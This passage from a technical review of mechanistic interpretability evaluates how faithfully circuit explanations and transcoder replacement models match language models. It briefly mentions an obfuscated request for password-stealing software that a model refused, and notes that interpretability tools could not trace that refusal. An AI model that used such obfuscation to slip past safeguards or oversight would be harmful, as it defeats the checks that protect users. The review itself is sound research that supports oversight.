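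A harsher test runs the full replacement model, without error nodes and with the attention heads computing as usual, so errors in earlier layers alter the input to later ones. Using the largest cross-layer transcoder for their 18-layer research model, Ameisen and colleagues found that the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of prompts.

They had chosen prompts that the original model completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence, to leave out trivial cases, which affects how their figure compares with others. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* reports 59% token accuracy for GPT-2 small. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that a replacement for a 0.6-billion-parameter model matched the original's top token 98.7% of the time on prompts from the tasks under study. A crude replacement can still get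 the next word right when it is fairly obvious, so the useful figure for a particular circuit is the match rate on the kind of prompt it is supposed to explain.

Replacing layers in stages helps find where errors build up. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) does this for an image model. Performance stayed close to the original's when transcoders replaced only late layers, and degraded when they replaced every layer at every position.

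Training a replacement to match the model's output more closely doesn't necessarily reduce the influence of the error nodes. When Lindsey and colleagues tried this on GPT-2 transcoders, the KL divergence between the replacement's next-token probabilities and the original's fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell, from 0.723 to 0.705. The fraction of variance unexplained barely changed. They suspect that a different balance in the training objective might have worked better.

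Error nodes also cluster on unusual inputs. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for password-stealing software written with scrambled spelling and capitals, which the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled tokens were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace where the features behind the refusal came from. They think this is unsurprising because the prompt was far from the text used to train the transcoder. A good average score on ordinary text is therefore weak evidence that the transcoder explains such a prompt well. Researchers could sort prompts by how poorly the model predicts them and compare error shares across the groups to measure how quickly the explanation gets worse as prompts become more unusual.

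### Perturbing both models

The local replacement model includes the error nodes, so it matches the original model as long as neither is changed. In a perturbation test, the analyst makes the same internal change to both models and compares the effects. This tests *mechanistic faithfulness*, which is whether the explanation responds as the original model does. The responses may differ partly because the error nodes are constants in the replacement model, while the computation they stand for in the original can respond to the change.

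Ameisen and colleagues perturbed features in their research model and compared the resulting changes in later layers with the predicted ones. One layer later, the predicted and true changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. These figures are consistent with a prediction that is roughly the right size but points about 37 degrees away from the true change. Two changes of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.8 have a normalised squared error of 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4.

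The discrepancy then compounded from layer to layer. The predicted direction got worse gradually, but errors in the predicted size could become very large, probably because of the frozen normalisation. If the predicted change is three times as long as the true one and has a cosine similarity of 0.7 with it, the normalised squared error is 1 + 9 − 4.2 = 5.8. Predicting no change would score 1, so beyond some depth the explanation can be less accurate than assuming that the perturbation did nothing. Larger dictionaries reconstructed activations better but were, if anything, slightly less faithful under perturbation, so shrinking the error nodes is not enough to make a replacement model behave like the original.

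The graph predicted individual connections more accurately over short distances. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graph and measured the effect on later features, limiting the intervention to a few layers. The rank correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.72. Both were absolute values, so the test could not detect a connection with the wrong sign.

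With attention frozen, fixed weights determine the direct effect of one feature on another. If a graph shows A exciting B and B exciting C, suppressing A will therefore almost certainly lower B, and the informative test is whether C falls too. Other choices by the researchers also made the tests easier to pass. They usually reported the range of layers that gave the largest effect, and they often had to push features to negative multiples of their normal activations before the output changed much. They suspect they need to overcompensate in this way because the features capture only part of the mechanism. An analyst who fixes the layers and strength beforehand will get weaker effects that are easier to interpret.

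In one addition example, a test supported the broad structure of an explanation but not all its details. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 36 + 59 with 95, and the graph has separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size. Suppressing the features for a last digit of 6 made the model answer 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 to get the last digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a last digit of 9 should have made it answer 92, but it answered 91. The two separate paths probably exist, but the account of what happens inside the last-digit path is less certain.

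### Removing the error nodes

Perturbing features tests the explained part of a graph. To test the unexplained part, an analyst can run the original model with each activation split into a reconstruction and an error, then remove the error nodes by replacing the errors with averages or zeros. If the model performs the task about as well as before, the unexplained part does not matter much for that behaviour.

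If performance drops, the analyst can restore selected later features to their values from an undisturbed run. How much performance recovers indicates how much of the errors' effect passed through those features. The drop also needs a control, because any disturbance of that size may reduce performance. One control is to ablate known features whose estimated importance matches that of the errors. Another is to swap in errors from other prompts, which keeps the activations realistic while changing the information the errors carry about the input.

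In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) considered error nodes as well as features when choosing what to include in a circuit. They trained sparse autoencoders on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of Pythia-70M, a six-layer language model, and studied subject-verb agreement. For each node, they estimated how much the model's preference between two verb forms would change if the node took its value from a contrasting prompt, such as "The teachers" in place of "The teacher". They included the nodes with a large estimated effect in the circuit.

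Feature circuits of fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas neuron circuits needed about 1,500 nodes to explain half of it. Newer neuron circuits in Llama are much smaller. The comparison favours feature circuits because each error node is a whole vector and can carry far more information than one neuron. Marks and colleagues therefore repeated the evaluation without error nodes. Removing the attention and MLP errors did moderate damage, but removing the residual stream errors severely disrupted the model and limited how well any circuit could perform.

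The dictionary errors mattered even though they amounted to only 1% to 15% of the variance of the activations. The difference between the two kinds of error also makes sense, because an MLP's error affects what one layer adds, while an error in the residual stream removes some of everything the model has computed so far, and this happens at every layer.

The opposite test was more encouraging. Ablating only a few of the circuit's features eliminated performance on the task, even with every error node left in place. The errors were necessary for good performance but not sufficient.

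Marks and colleagues also found a use for a circuit that was far from complete. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it could rely on gender. They inspected the 67 features in its circuit and ablated the 55 that looked irrelevant to profession. On a balanced set of biographies, the classifier's accuracy on profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, while its accuracy on gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance. Removing the features had the effect their labels suggested, even though the error nodes remained unexplained.

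### A subject-verb circuit in Gemma 2

In *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, Kutsyk, Hua and colleagues (2025) examined the error nodes. They used the language model Gemma 2 2B with Google's Gemma Scope dictionaries, and prompts such as "The girls that the assistants hate", where the next verb must agree with "girls". In the circuit that Marks and colleagues had published for this task, the most important error nodes were at the last token, in a chain through the middle layers.

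They first had to fix the faithfulness measurement. A circuit of about 1,000 nodes had an average faithfulness score of 0.833, but prompts on which the model barely preferred either verb had extreme scores. They kept only the 16,433 of 50,538 prompts on which the model favoured the right verb by a margin of more than 4. The average fell to 0.526, and the scores split into two clusters. The first average had obscured the fact that the circuit worked on about half of these prompts and failed almost completely on the rest.

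They then replaced the residual stream's errors at the last token with their averages in every layer except the final two, and faithfulness fell to 0.13. They first guessed that the errors served to build one later feature, in layer 18, that represents a plural subject, but restoring that feature was not enough. Restoring about 25 of the most important features in layers 18 and 19 brought faithfulness back to roughly 0.75 to 0.85, depending on the details of the ablation, whereas restoring features in layers 16 and 17 did little. So most of the errors' influence on this task appears to pass through a modest number of features that people can inspect.

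Restoring the values does not reveal what the errors contain. The restored values came from an undisturbed run and already include the errors' effects, so putting them back supplies the result of the missing computation without explaining it. A failure to recover would have refuted the researchers' hypothesis, but a recovery is consistent with several explanations.

The researchers' preferred explanation is that the network builds some features over several consecutive layers. A dictionary trained on one layer would capture such a feature only when it is complete, and the intermediate steps would go into the errors. This would explain why the error nodes form a chain leading to recognisable features. The researchers tried to test this explanation with a *crosscoder*, a dictionary that learns from several layers at once, but abandoned the attempt because too many of its features never activated.

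A simpler possibility is that the errors contain ordinary features that the dictionaries never learned. Kutsyk and colleagues find this odd, because about a dozen dictionaries in a row would have to miss the same features on a very common grammatical task. The objection is reasonable, but dictionaries with similar designs and training data may well miss the same features. If the errors do contain unlearned features, their influence on the task should shrink as the dictionaries grow.

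Copying error nodes from a prompt with the opposite grammatical number shifted the model towards the other verb form, so the errors carry information about the subject. Removing the errors deletes this information, but it could also disrupt later layers by pushing activations out of the range they normally receive. Removing the linearly predictable part of the error and the remainder separately would help to tell these two effects apart.

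Ablating errors in a few neighbouring layers before layer 10 did little harm, with faithfulness staying above 0.8, though ablating features of similar estimated importance did even less. Removing the errors of all eight layers from 11 to 18 cut faithfulness to about 0.3, while removing features with a greater total importance was much less destructive. The researchers warn that these comparisons are noisy and that they lacked an ideal control, an artificial error made of known features.

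The choice of ablation mattered here too. When they set the errors to zero instead of to their averages, restoring 100 features in layers 16 to 19 returned faithfulness to 1.0. They had expected zeroing to be more disruptive and could not explain the result.

### Self-repair

All of these ablation figures can understate the importance of what was removed, because later components can make up for it. Suppose one component adds 2 to a logit and a backup adds 0.5. If the backup adds 2 when the first component is missing, the total falls only from 2.5 to 2. The analyst measures an effect of 0.5 for a component that normally contributes 2. The mild effect of removing errors from a few layers may partly reflect this *self-repair*, in which case those errors matter more than they seem to.

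Redundancy has a similar effect on features. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) ablated the features of cross-layer transcoders one at a time and measured no effect for most of them. On average, only about 185 features had any effect in Gemma 2 2B and about 255 in Llama 3.2 1B. Beyond those features, a ranking based on single ablations was effectively random, and circuits built from it stopped improving. Ranking features by gradients, which does not require removing any, worked better.

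An analyst can measure self-repair by running the ablation twice, once with later components free to respond and once with them held at their recorded values. In the example above, the second run would give the full effect of 2, and the difference of 1.5 between the runs is the repair. Ablating several error nodes together also helps, since it may remove the backup along with the original.

### A perfect reconstruction that skips a step

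The unexplained part has so far been visible as error nodes, but a replacement can have no reconstruction error and still be wrong about the mechanism. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) compares this problem to sorting, where many algorithms put a list in the same order.

Researchers have demonstrated this with a small network whose weights they set by hand, so that they knew the true circuit. It takes four inputs, each +1 or −1, and computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), which is true when a differs from b and c differs from d. The first layer has four neurons:

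e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1).

When a is 1 and b is −1, e is 1 and f is 0. When a and b are equal, e and f are both 0. The second layer has a single neuron, i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1), which is 1 only if the two values in each pair differ.

The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. With enough pressure towards sparsity, it reconstructed both layers perfectly using eight first-layer features and no second-layer features. The eight features acted as a lookup table. Four of them activated on the four input combinations for which the answer is true, and wrote that answer directly into the second layer's output. A graph made from this transcoder would have no error nodes and perfect scores, but it would omit the step in which the second layer uses the first layer's results.

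An analyst can detect the omission by intervening on the network. For the input (1, −1, 1, −1), e and g are both 1, so i is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. Setting e to 0 in the original network changes i to 0. In the transcoder's account, the inputs produce i directly, so changing e has no effect and the prediction stays at 1. The residual error, which was 0 on every ordinary input, is 1 after the intervention. Testing inputs other than +1 and −1 might also reveal the lookup table, since its training never constrained it there.

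The training objective favours such shortcuts. The sparsity penalty applies to active features, and an active feature can write to additional layers with little added penalty. In the version that Ameisen and colleagues use, the penalty depends on the combined length of everything a feature writes. One feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of two layers has a combined length of √2, or about 1.4, while two separate features, one for each layer, would have a total length of 2. Training therefore pushes the transcoder to merge an intermediate step with the one before it whenever it can still rebuild the outputs.

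There is indirect evidence of the same tendency in real language models. In a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2 small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while per-layer transcoders had similar numbers throughout. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of the contribution to the top answer came from the first two layers in cross-layer graphs, but was spread fairly evenly across layers in per-layer graphs. Some of this difference may be legitimate, because cross-layer transcoders are partly meant to merge features that a model merely amplifies from layer to layer. Nobody has an independent record of the true circuits in these models to check against.

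Ameisen and colleagues give an example in which the two effects are hard to separate. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph has a path of seven successive Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder collapses into features in the first layer. The per-layer graph also has Copenhagen and Denmark features that strengthen each other in turn, an interaction the cross-layer graph leaves out. If the original model has this interaction, the cross-layer graph is wrong about it. The cross-layer transcoder's shorter paths probably help its replacement score, but they can also omit real steps.

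Explanations can also be compared with already known mechanisms. Goodfire studied GPT-2 small on prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", where the model should continue with a number above 11. Earlier work had found neurons that promote later years and suppress earlier ones for a given starting year. Some of the transcoder's features were much narrower. One contributed only when the starting year was between 06 and 14. Lindsey and colleagues describe a similar mismatch for addition, where attribution graphs contain lookup-table features for particular combinations of digits but do not recover the helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark found. They think transcoders can break up geometric structure because training rewards preserving information but not its arrangement.

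Such a mismatch does not show which description is wrong, because a graph built from one prompt tends to favour features specific to that prompt. The analyst can build graphs with both kinds of transcoder and look for an intermediate feature that appears in only one of them. The analyst can then ablate that feature's direction in the original model, on prompts chosen beforehand, to test whether later computation depends on it.

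## Deciding what the circuit may be said to explain

A researcher who has measured a circuit's residual errors and tested it with interventions still has to decide what to claim. Papers on circuits make three kinds of claim, and each needs different evidence.

A *contribution* claim describes a component's effect, for example that an attention head raises the logit of the correct name on a certain kind of prompt. A well-controlled ablation can establish this even if much of the network remains unexplained. For example, wheels add 1.6 to the car neuron's pre-activation whether or not anyone knows what the third input does.

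A *sufficiency* claim is that the whole circuit still produces the behaviour when everything outside it is ablated, and the faithfulness score measures this. The claim is strictly about an altered network, in which the omitted components take average values or values from another prompt.

A *full-mechanism* claim describes the network as it normally runs. It holds that the circuit is how the model produces the behaviour and that nothing else of note is involved. Readers easily take a paper to be claiming this when it speaks of "the IOI circuit", as though the task had only one. The argument for it has four premises:

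1. The circuit's predictions match the model.
2. The tests cover the inputs that the claim is about.
3. Whatever lies outside the circuit has little effect on the behaviour.
4. No other circuit fits as well.

According to Sharkey and colleagues, researchers commonly judge circuits by faithfulness, completeness (whether anything outside the circuit matters) and minimality (whether anything inside it is unnecessary). Faithfulness and completeness help assess how well a circuit matches what it is meant to explain and what it leaves out. None of the three shows that the tests covered enough inputs, and even when a circuit has no unnecessary parts, other circuits may fit too.

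### Matching the model's mistakes

If a circuit is how a model performs a task, it should make mistakes on the same prompts as the model. Zhang and colleagues tested this by comparing each circuit's choice with the model's choice rather than with the right answer. They reported agreement separately for prompts the model got right and prompts it got wrong. In the indirect object identification task, GPT-2 small had to choose between the two names in the prompt, and it chose the wrong one on 884 of 100,000 prompts.

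The hand-built circuit of 26 attention heads has a faithfulness score of 0.956 when the omitted heads are set to their averages. It agreed with the model on 99.5% of the prompts that the model answered correctly, but reproduced only 15.2% of the model's errors. Because there were only two names to choose from, the circuit gave the right answer on the other 84.8% of the prompts the model got wrong, which made it more accurate than the model.

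Pooling the prompts would have hidden this, because the circuit's overall agreement with the model is high, at about 98.8%. A rule that always picks the right name would agree with the model even more often, 99.1% of the time.

Three automatic search methods produced circuits that reproduced between 11.4% and 41.7% of the errors under the same ablation. The search objective did not cause this shortfall, because it rewarded matching the model's full output, including on prompts that the model got wrong. The circuits may have missed errors because only 135 of the 13,000 prompts in the search data contained them. Giving the error prompts half of the total weight in one method raised error reproduction from 9.3% to 37.0%, but lowered agreement on the other prompts from 98.7% to 91.0%.

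The gap between how well a circuit reproduces right and wrong answers persists even where errors are common. Gemma 2 2B got 38.4% of the search examples wrong on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. A circuit with 1% of the model's connections reproduced 80.3% of the model's right answers but only 54.4% of its wrong ones.

Circuits may reproduce fewer of a model's errors than its right answers because the model makes most of its errors when it is almost undecided, so any small disturbance could flip them. To test this, Zhang and colleagues paired each error with a prompt the model answered correctly and on which it preferred its answer by nearly the same margin, to within 0.1 logits. This narrowed some of the gaps between errors and right answers. For Llama 3.1 8B on ARC-Challenge, a circuit with 2% of the connections reproduced 80.0% of all the right answers and 54.9%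 of the errors, but only 46.7% of the matched right answers. The circuit did poorly on near ties whether the model was right or wrong.

The hand-built circuit did not improve. On matched prompts, it agreed with 94.9% of the model's right answers and 14.8% of its errors. Random disturbance would flip close choices in both directions at similar rates, but this circuit almost always moved the choice towards the right name, so its residual error at the output is systematic.

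### What the hand-built circuit omitted

Zhang and colleagues then searched for the missing parts among 3,574 possible additions, each an attention head at a particular token position. They used gradients to propose candidates and exact tests to choose among them. The search rewarded reproducing errors and penalised both size and loss of agreement on correct prompts. It selected 63 additions.

The model got 225 of 26,000 held-out prompts wrong. The additions raised the share of these errors that the circuit reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1%, but lowered its agreement with the model on the other prompts from 99.34% to 98.93%. The larger circuit reproduced 137 more of the model's errors and 106 fewer of its correct answers.

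Adding almost anything helps a little, because it brings the circuit closer to the full model. Random additions with the same structure reproduced between 17% and 41% of the errors, with a median of 29%. A constant push towards the repeated name, set so that the same number of correct answers was lost, reproduced only 20.4% of them. A constant therefore cannot repair the circuit, because the circuit's error depends on the prompt.

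The gain has limits. On another 5,200 prompts, agreement on correct answers fell by 0.85 percentage points, more than the 0.5 the researchers had allowed. When resampled values replaced averages, the additions raised error reproduction from 40.9% to 60.9%.

The original circuit contains heads that detect the repeated name and steer later, name-copying heads away from it. Some of the added heads carry information from the object in the sentence, such as "bone" in "gave a bone to", and this changes the steering signal. Copying the changed signal into the original circuit reproduced 120 of the 137 recovered errors. Replacing the object information with that from the word "snack" restored the right answer on 107 of the 137. So the choice between two names depends partly on what is being given, which a description of the task would be unlikely to mention. The researchers could not say which property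 of the object matters.

Zhang and colleagues call error reproduction a necessary but not sufficient test. A circuit can produce the model's wrong answer through a different mechanism, and finding out whether it does requires interventions.

### The inputs where a circuit does worst

The premise about coverage fails if the circuit breaks down on inputs that barely affect the average. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024), uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso looked for the inputs on which three published circuits did worst. These were the hand-built circuit above, one that completes a range of years with a later year, and one that predicts the next argument name in a Python function's documentation. For each task, they combined 1,000 prompts with 1,000 replacement prompts that supplied the resampled values, and measured the KL divergence between the model's next-token probabilities and the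 circuit's on all million pairs.

| Circuit | Mean divergence | 99th percentile | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Python documentation | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Later year | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

The worst prompts for the indirect-object circuit often involved a kiss or a necklace. The researchers suggest that romantic contexts activate parts of the model outside the circuit that are inactive in ordinary contexts. This is a guess, but Zhang and colleagues' experiment with "snack", which used a different method, also suggests that the object matters. The prompts in the 2024 test used only eight objects, so the circuit may do even worse on others.

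The Python circuit failed for a different reason. Seven of its ten worst pairs shared one replacement prompt, which contained an argument called "file", and the circuit tended to predict "file" even though the original prompt did not contain it. The year circuit did worst when the original year ended in a high number such as 94, which leaves few valid completions, and the replacement ended in 01, which leaves nearly all of them valid. This was predictable from the task. Even in its ten worst cases, the year circuit's top answer matched the model's.

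These divergences are partly due to a harsh ablation. The replacement prompts could differ from the originals in object and place as well as in names, whereas the original datasets paired prompts more closely. The comparison between circuits is more informative than the absolute values, and the year circuit compares well with the others.

The largest error in a random sample of prompts can bound a high percentile of the error, with a confidence that depends on the sample size, but no sample is large enough to bound the maximum. The chance that 59 independent prompts all have errors below the true 95th percentile is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 5%, so the largest of the 59 errors is an upper bound on that percentile with 95% confidence. By the formula that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso derive, bounding the 99.9th percentile with 99.9% confidence takes about 31,000 prompts if the analyst takes the bound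 from just above that percentile in the sample instead of using the largest error.

Formal verification can cover a whole region of inputs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) joins a small image network to a copy reduced to the circuit and feeds both the same input. A verification program then tries to prove that their outputs stay within a fixed tolerance of each other for every image in a small neighbourhood of the test images. Of the circuits that stayed within the tolerance on sampled images, only 9.5% to 46.5%, depending on the dataset, did so throughout the neighbourhood. When the search removed a part of the network only if the program could prove that the outputs would stay within the tolerance, every circuit passed, and the circuits were only slightly larger.

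On one dataset of photographs, the search took about 50 minutes per circuit instead of a quarter of a second, and verification does not yet scale to leading models. Each proof also covers only a tiny neighbourhood, so it does not apply to an image of something new.

### Worst-case bounds on the remainder

Ablating the unexplained part with one set of reference values shows only what happens for those values. The strictest alternative is to assume that it takes whatever values harm the model's performance most. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) calls this *pessimal ablation* and uses it to prove a lower bound on a model's accuracy.

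Researchers trained 151 one-layer transformers, each with a single attention head and a different random starting point, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models were about 99.9% accurate. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one less than it, then copies what it attends to.

Running the model on all 64⁴ sequences, about 17 million, proves its accuracy without any understanding of how it works. A shorter proof uses the explanation to skip cases, and must assume the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out.

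| Proof | Approximate operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Split the model into its separate paths | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use how attention depends on number size | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without a correction for shared variables | 2 million | 34.9% |

The correction in the last row recovers information that is lost when each term is minimised separately. Suppose one term is 5 when y is 0 and 0 when y is 1, and another is 0 when y is 0 and 5 when y is 1. Their sum is always 5, but minimising each separately gives a lower bound of 0, because it lets y be 1 for one term and 0 for the other. Moving the part of the second term that depends on y into the first before minimising gives a bound of 5. In the last row, accounting for this shared dependence doubled the guarantee with very little extra work.

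Across the models, proofs of similar length gave tighter bounds where the explanation was more accurate, meaning the attention scores came closer to depending only on number size. The bound can therefore be used to grade an explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for this because they favor explanations that are both accurate and simple.

The method's main weakness is that worst-case errors compound. Suppose each of 30 successive steps is right to within 10%. If all 30 errors have the same sign, the result can be 17 times too large. If their signs are random, the result is usually between 0.5 and 1.5 times the right value. Gross and colleagues ran into this problem in a one-layer network. When they approximated each of the matrices behind the attention scores separately, the bound on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which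 made the guarantee worthless. The bounds that Yip and colleagues proved on their integration error were loose for a similar reason. A failed proof may therefore reveal little about the circuit.

### Treating the remainder as unstructured

Gross and colleagues suggest relaxing the worst case to a typical case, which means estimating the effect of the unexplained part by assuming that it has no structure. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies estimates of this kind. One of its examples is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of the integers from 101 to 120. Without calculating any roots, one can presume that each digit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, which gives an average of 4.5 and an estimate of 90 for the 20 digits. The true sum is 78. A worst-case argument from the same information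 could only place it between 0 and 180.

They propose that a good estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If G(Y | π) is the estimate of a quantity Y given the arguments π, then

G(Y − G(Y | π) | π) = 0.

The best guess about an estimate's remaining error, using the same information as the estimate, should be zero. If it were positive, the estimate should have been higher. A stronger version requires the error to be uncorrelated with any other estimate made from that information, since otherwise adding a multiple of the other estimate would improve the result.

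The tests for systematic error apply the same standard to a circuit. An analyst must look for a pattern that would make the errors add up before assuming that they largely cancel.

Passing those tests does not prove that the remainder is unstructured, because the analyst may not have tried the right predictor. The 63 additions to the hand-built circuit affect the answer on fewer than 1% of prompts, so they would have looked like noise to anyone using averages.

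There is also no general method for making such estimates. Christiano and colleagues show that it is intractable to compute a linear estimator that meets even an exact version of their standard for one natural problem, estimating the average product of several correlated Gaussian variables. Wu and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center estimate a network's average output without running it, but they have good guarantees only for random weights. For trained networks, they suggest splitting the weights into a structured part, which training has selected, and a random part, but they leave this to future work. A circuit can be seen as a proposal for the structured part.

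Worst-case bounds on the error are reliable but often too loose to be informative. An estimate that assumes the errors are unrelated is usually informative, but it can be wrong without any sign of it. Where a bound is feasible, it is useful to report both, because the gap between them shows how much the case for the explanation depends on that assumption.

### Other circuits that fit as well

Hadad and colleagues give a small example of a network with several perfect circuits. It has two inputs, x and y, each 0 or 1. Component A outputs y, B and C both output x, D and E both output x XOR y, and F always outputs 0. The network combines all six outputs with XOR. The duplicates cancel, so the output is always y.

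With omitted components set to 0, the circuit {A} gives the right output on every input. So does {B, D}, because x XOR (x XOR y) is y. The two circuits share no components, and although each is sufficient, neither is the full mechanism. Flipping A's output in the full network flips the answer, which {B, D} does not predict. Flipping B's output also flips the answer, which {A} does not predict.

The example also shows that testing components one at a time can mislead. The circuit {A, B, C} works, and removing any one component breaks it. Removing B and C together does not break it, so the circuit contains two unnecessary components that would seem essential if each were ablated alone.

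Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted such alternatives in trained networks. Their main example had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR. Of its possible subcircuits, 85 gave the right answer every time. For each of these, they found an average of 536 ways to read the neurons as logic gates consistent with the activations.

Interventions that swapped internal values between inputs did not show which of two candidate algorithms the network used. The network responded exactly as each algorithm predicted, and together the two algorithms fitted it in 159 different ways. Increasing the size of the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000.

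These totals overstate the difficulty somewhat. They can include both a circuit and a larger one that contains it, and the circuit test compared only final answers. The number of valid explanations also fell as networks had to compute more functions at once, up to about four. Large language models perform many tasks with the same components, so they may have fewer alternative explanations. Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models has to show why.

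*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* extracted 75 circuits for copying a word sequence from five Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, using words of different frequencies. The circuits for rare and common words had different connections, but the connections found for one frequency generally helped on the others too. In the four larger models, a core shared by the circuits for most frequencies recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between rare and common words also indicated that the model handles both in the same way.

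The paper concludes that the search picks one of many interchangeable sets of connections, because redundant paths let it drop different connections each time. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes the same instability. Small edits to the examples used in the search, even replacing some with equivalent ones, can produce an entirely different circuit. To address this, *Certified Circuits* models the edits by deleting examples and keeps only the components whose membership in the circuit provably survives any edit up to a given size.

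Two circuits with different connections may describe the same computation through redundant paths, in which case the explanation still holds, although the list of connections is partly arbitrary. The problem is more serious if the circuits imply different algorithms, because they then predict different responses to some intervention. The analyst should look for that intervention and run it on the full network. If no feasible test separates the circuits, the analyst should call either one "a circuit that suffices" rather than "the circuit".

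### What a partial explanation can still claim

Few circuits satisfy all four premises, but the others may still explain something. Méloux and colleagues describe a pragmatic view on which an explanation only has to predict the network's behaviour or let people control it. On this view, several explanations can be valid at once, much as physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different entities but give identical predictions.

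The indirect-object circuit shows why partial explanations can be useful. The heads that it assigned to steering and to copying names also produced most of the recovered errors once they received the changed signal. The 2026 work therefore left the claims about what those heads contribute largely intact, but it refuted the claim that nothing else affects which name the model predicts. Similarly, Marks and colleagues could remove gender from a classifier's decisions without explaining the error nodes in its circuit. In compact proofs, partial understanding still gives a guarantee, though a weaker one, such as a proof of 70% accuracy.

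This defence is limited because an omitted part can change what an included part does. On most of the recovered errors, the heads that normally steer the model away from the repeated name steer it towards that name instead. The claim that these heads suppress the repeated name is therefore true of most prompts but false of some, so it has to specify the prompts on which it was tested.

The choice of examples also limits the conclusions. Sharkey and colleagues use the term *streetlight interpretability* for studying tasks because they are easy to define and analyse. Good partial explanations of such tasks are weak evidence that the same methods will work on an arbitrary task.

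Calling an explanation "partial" can also become an excuse for any failure. A researcher can avoid this by stating beforehand which result would refute the claim. For a steering head, that result could be that ablating the head leaves the logit of the repeated name unchanged on new prompts.

### Claims that something is absent

A partial explanation can support the claim that a mechanism exists, because the unexplained part of the network is mostly irrelevant to that claim. It cannot establish that a mechanism is absent, because the unexplained part could contain it. This limit applies to claims that a classifier no longer uses gender, or that a model has no mechanism that would make it behave dangerously on certain inputs.

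A small fraction of variance unexplained does not rule out large errors on rare inputs. Suppose an omitted feature has an activation of 5 on one input in 10,000 and 0 otherwise. It adds about 0.0025 to the variance. If the total variance is 1, a circuit that misses the feature can leave only 0.25% of the variance unexplained and still be badly wrong on every input where the feature is active.

Testing on sampled inputs has the same problem. If a behaviour never appears in 1,000 independent prompts, one can be 95% confident only that it occurs on fewer than about 0.3% of such prompts, because 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. At that rate, a system that answers a million such prompts a day could show the behaviour 3,000 times. The 0.3% bound also holds only if future prompts resemble the tested ones, and they won't if somebody is searching for inputs that trigger the behaviour.

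Wu and colleagues similarly point out that estimating a rare event's probability from N samples is worse than guessing zero when the true probability is below 1/N. Their method, which calculates the probability from the weights, did much better. With about as much compute as 5,695 samples take, its relative error was under 30% for events a hundred times rarer than 1 in 5,695. These networks also had random weights, whereas a claim of absence usually concerns something that training might have produced.

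*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* is a good example of how to report a negative result. It found no reliable evidence that the Pythia models copy rare and common words by different mechanisms, and checked that its tests could have found a difference. The researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules, one that copies from the prompt and another that relies on memorised pairs. In six of these models, direct ablation confirmed that the rules used different components, and the search and comparison used on Pythia detected the difference.

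They also reported that the smallest advantage the test had an 80% chance of detecting was 0.013 to 0.026, depending on the model, on an accuracy scale from 0 to 1. The test could have missed smaller advantages. They restricted the conclusion to connections between whole components because the test would not have detected differences between token positions or between features inside a component.

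When researchers find no effect, they can defensibly claim only that a test able to detect effects of a given size found none on the inputs tested and at the level of detail used. Any stronger claim needs a bound that holds for every input, and so far researchers can prove such bounds only for small networks.

### What a circuit report should state

- **The claim.** Contribution, sufficiency or full mechanism, for which activation or behaviour, and at what level (heads, neurons, features, connections or token positions).
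- **The inputs.** How the researchers chose them, how many they used to find the circuit and how many to test it, and how many of the test inputs the model gets wrong.
- **The prediction.** Which parts stay active, what replaces the rest, and which constants come from fitting.
- **The residual error.** Its average, its spread and the result of each test for a pattern. For a faithfulness score, the values for the model, the circuit and the empty circuit.
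- **Agreement with the model.** Separate figures for the prompts the model gets right and wrong, at several circuit sizes, with near ties matched.
- **The worst cases.** The inputs with the largest errors, what they have in common, and a high percentile with its sample size.
- **The remainder.** What happened when the researchers changed it, including any error nodes, and whether their figure is a bound or an estimate that assumes no structure.
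- **Rival circuits.** Which parts recur when the search runs on fresh data, and which interventions could separate the circuit from the alternatives.
- **Absences.** The positive control and the smallest effect that the test would have detected.
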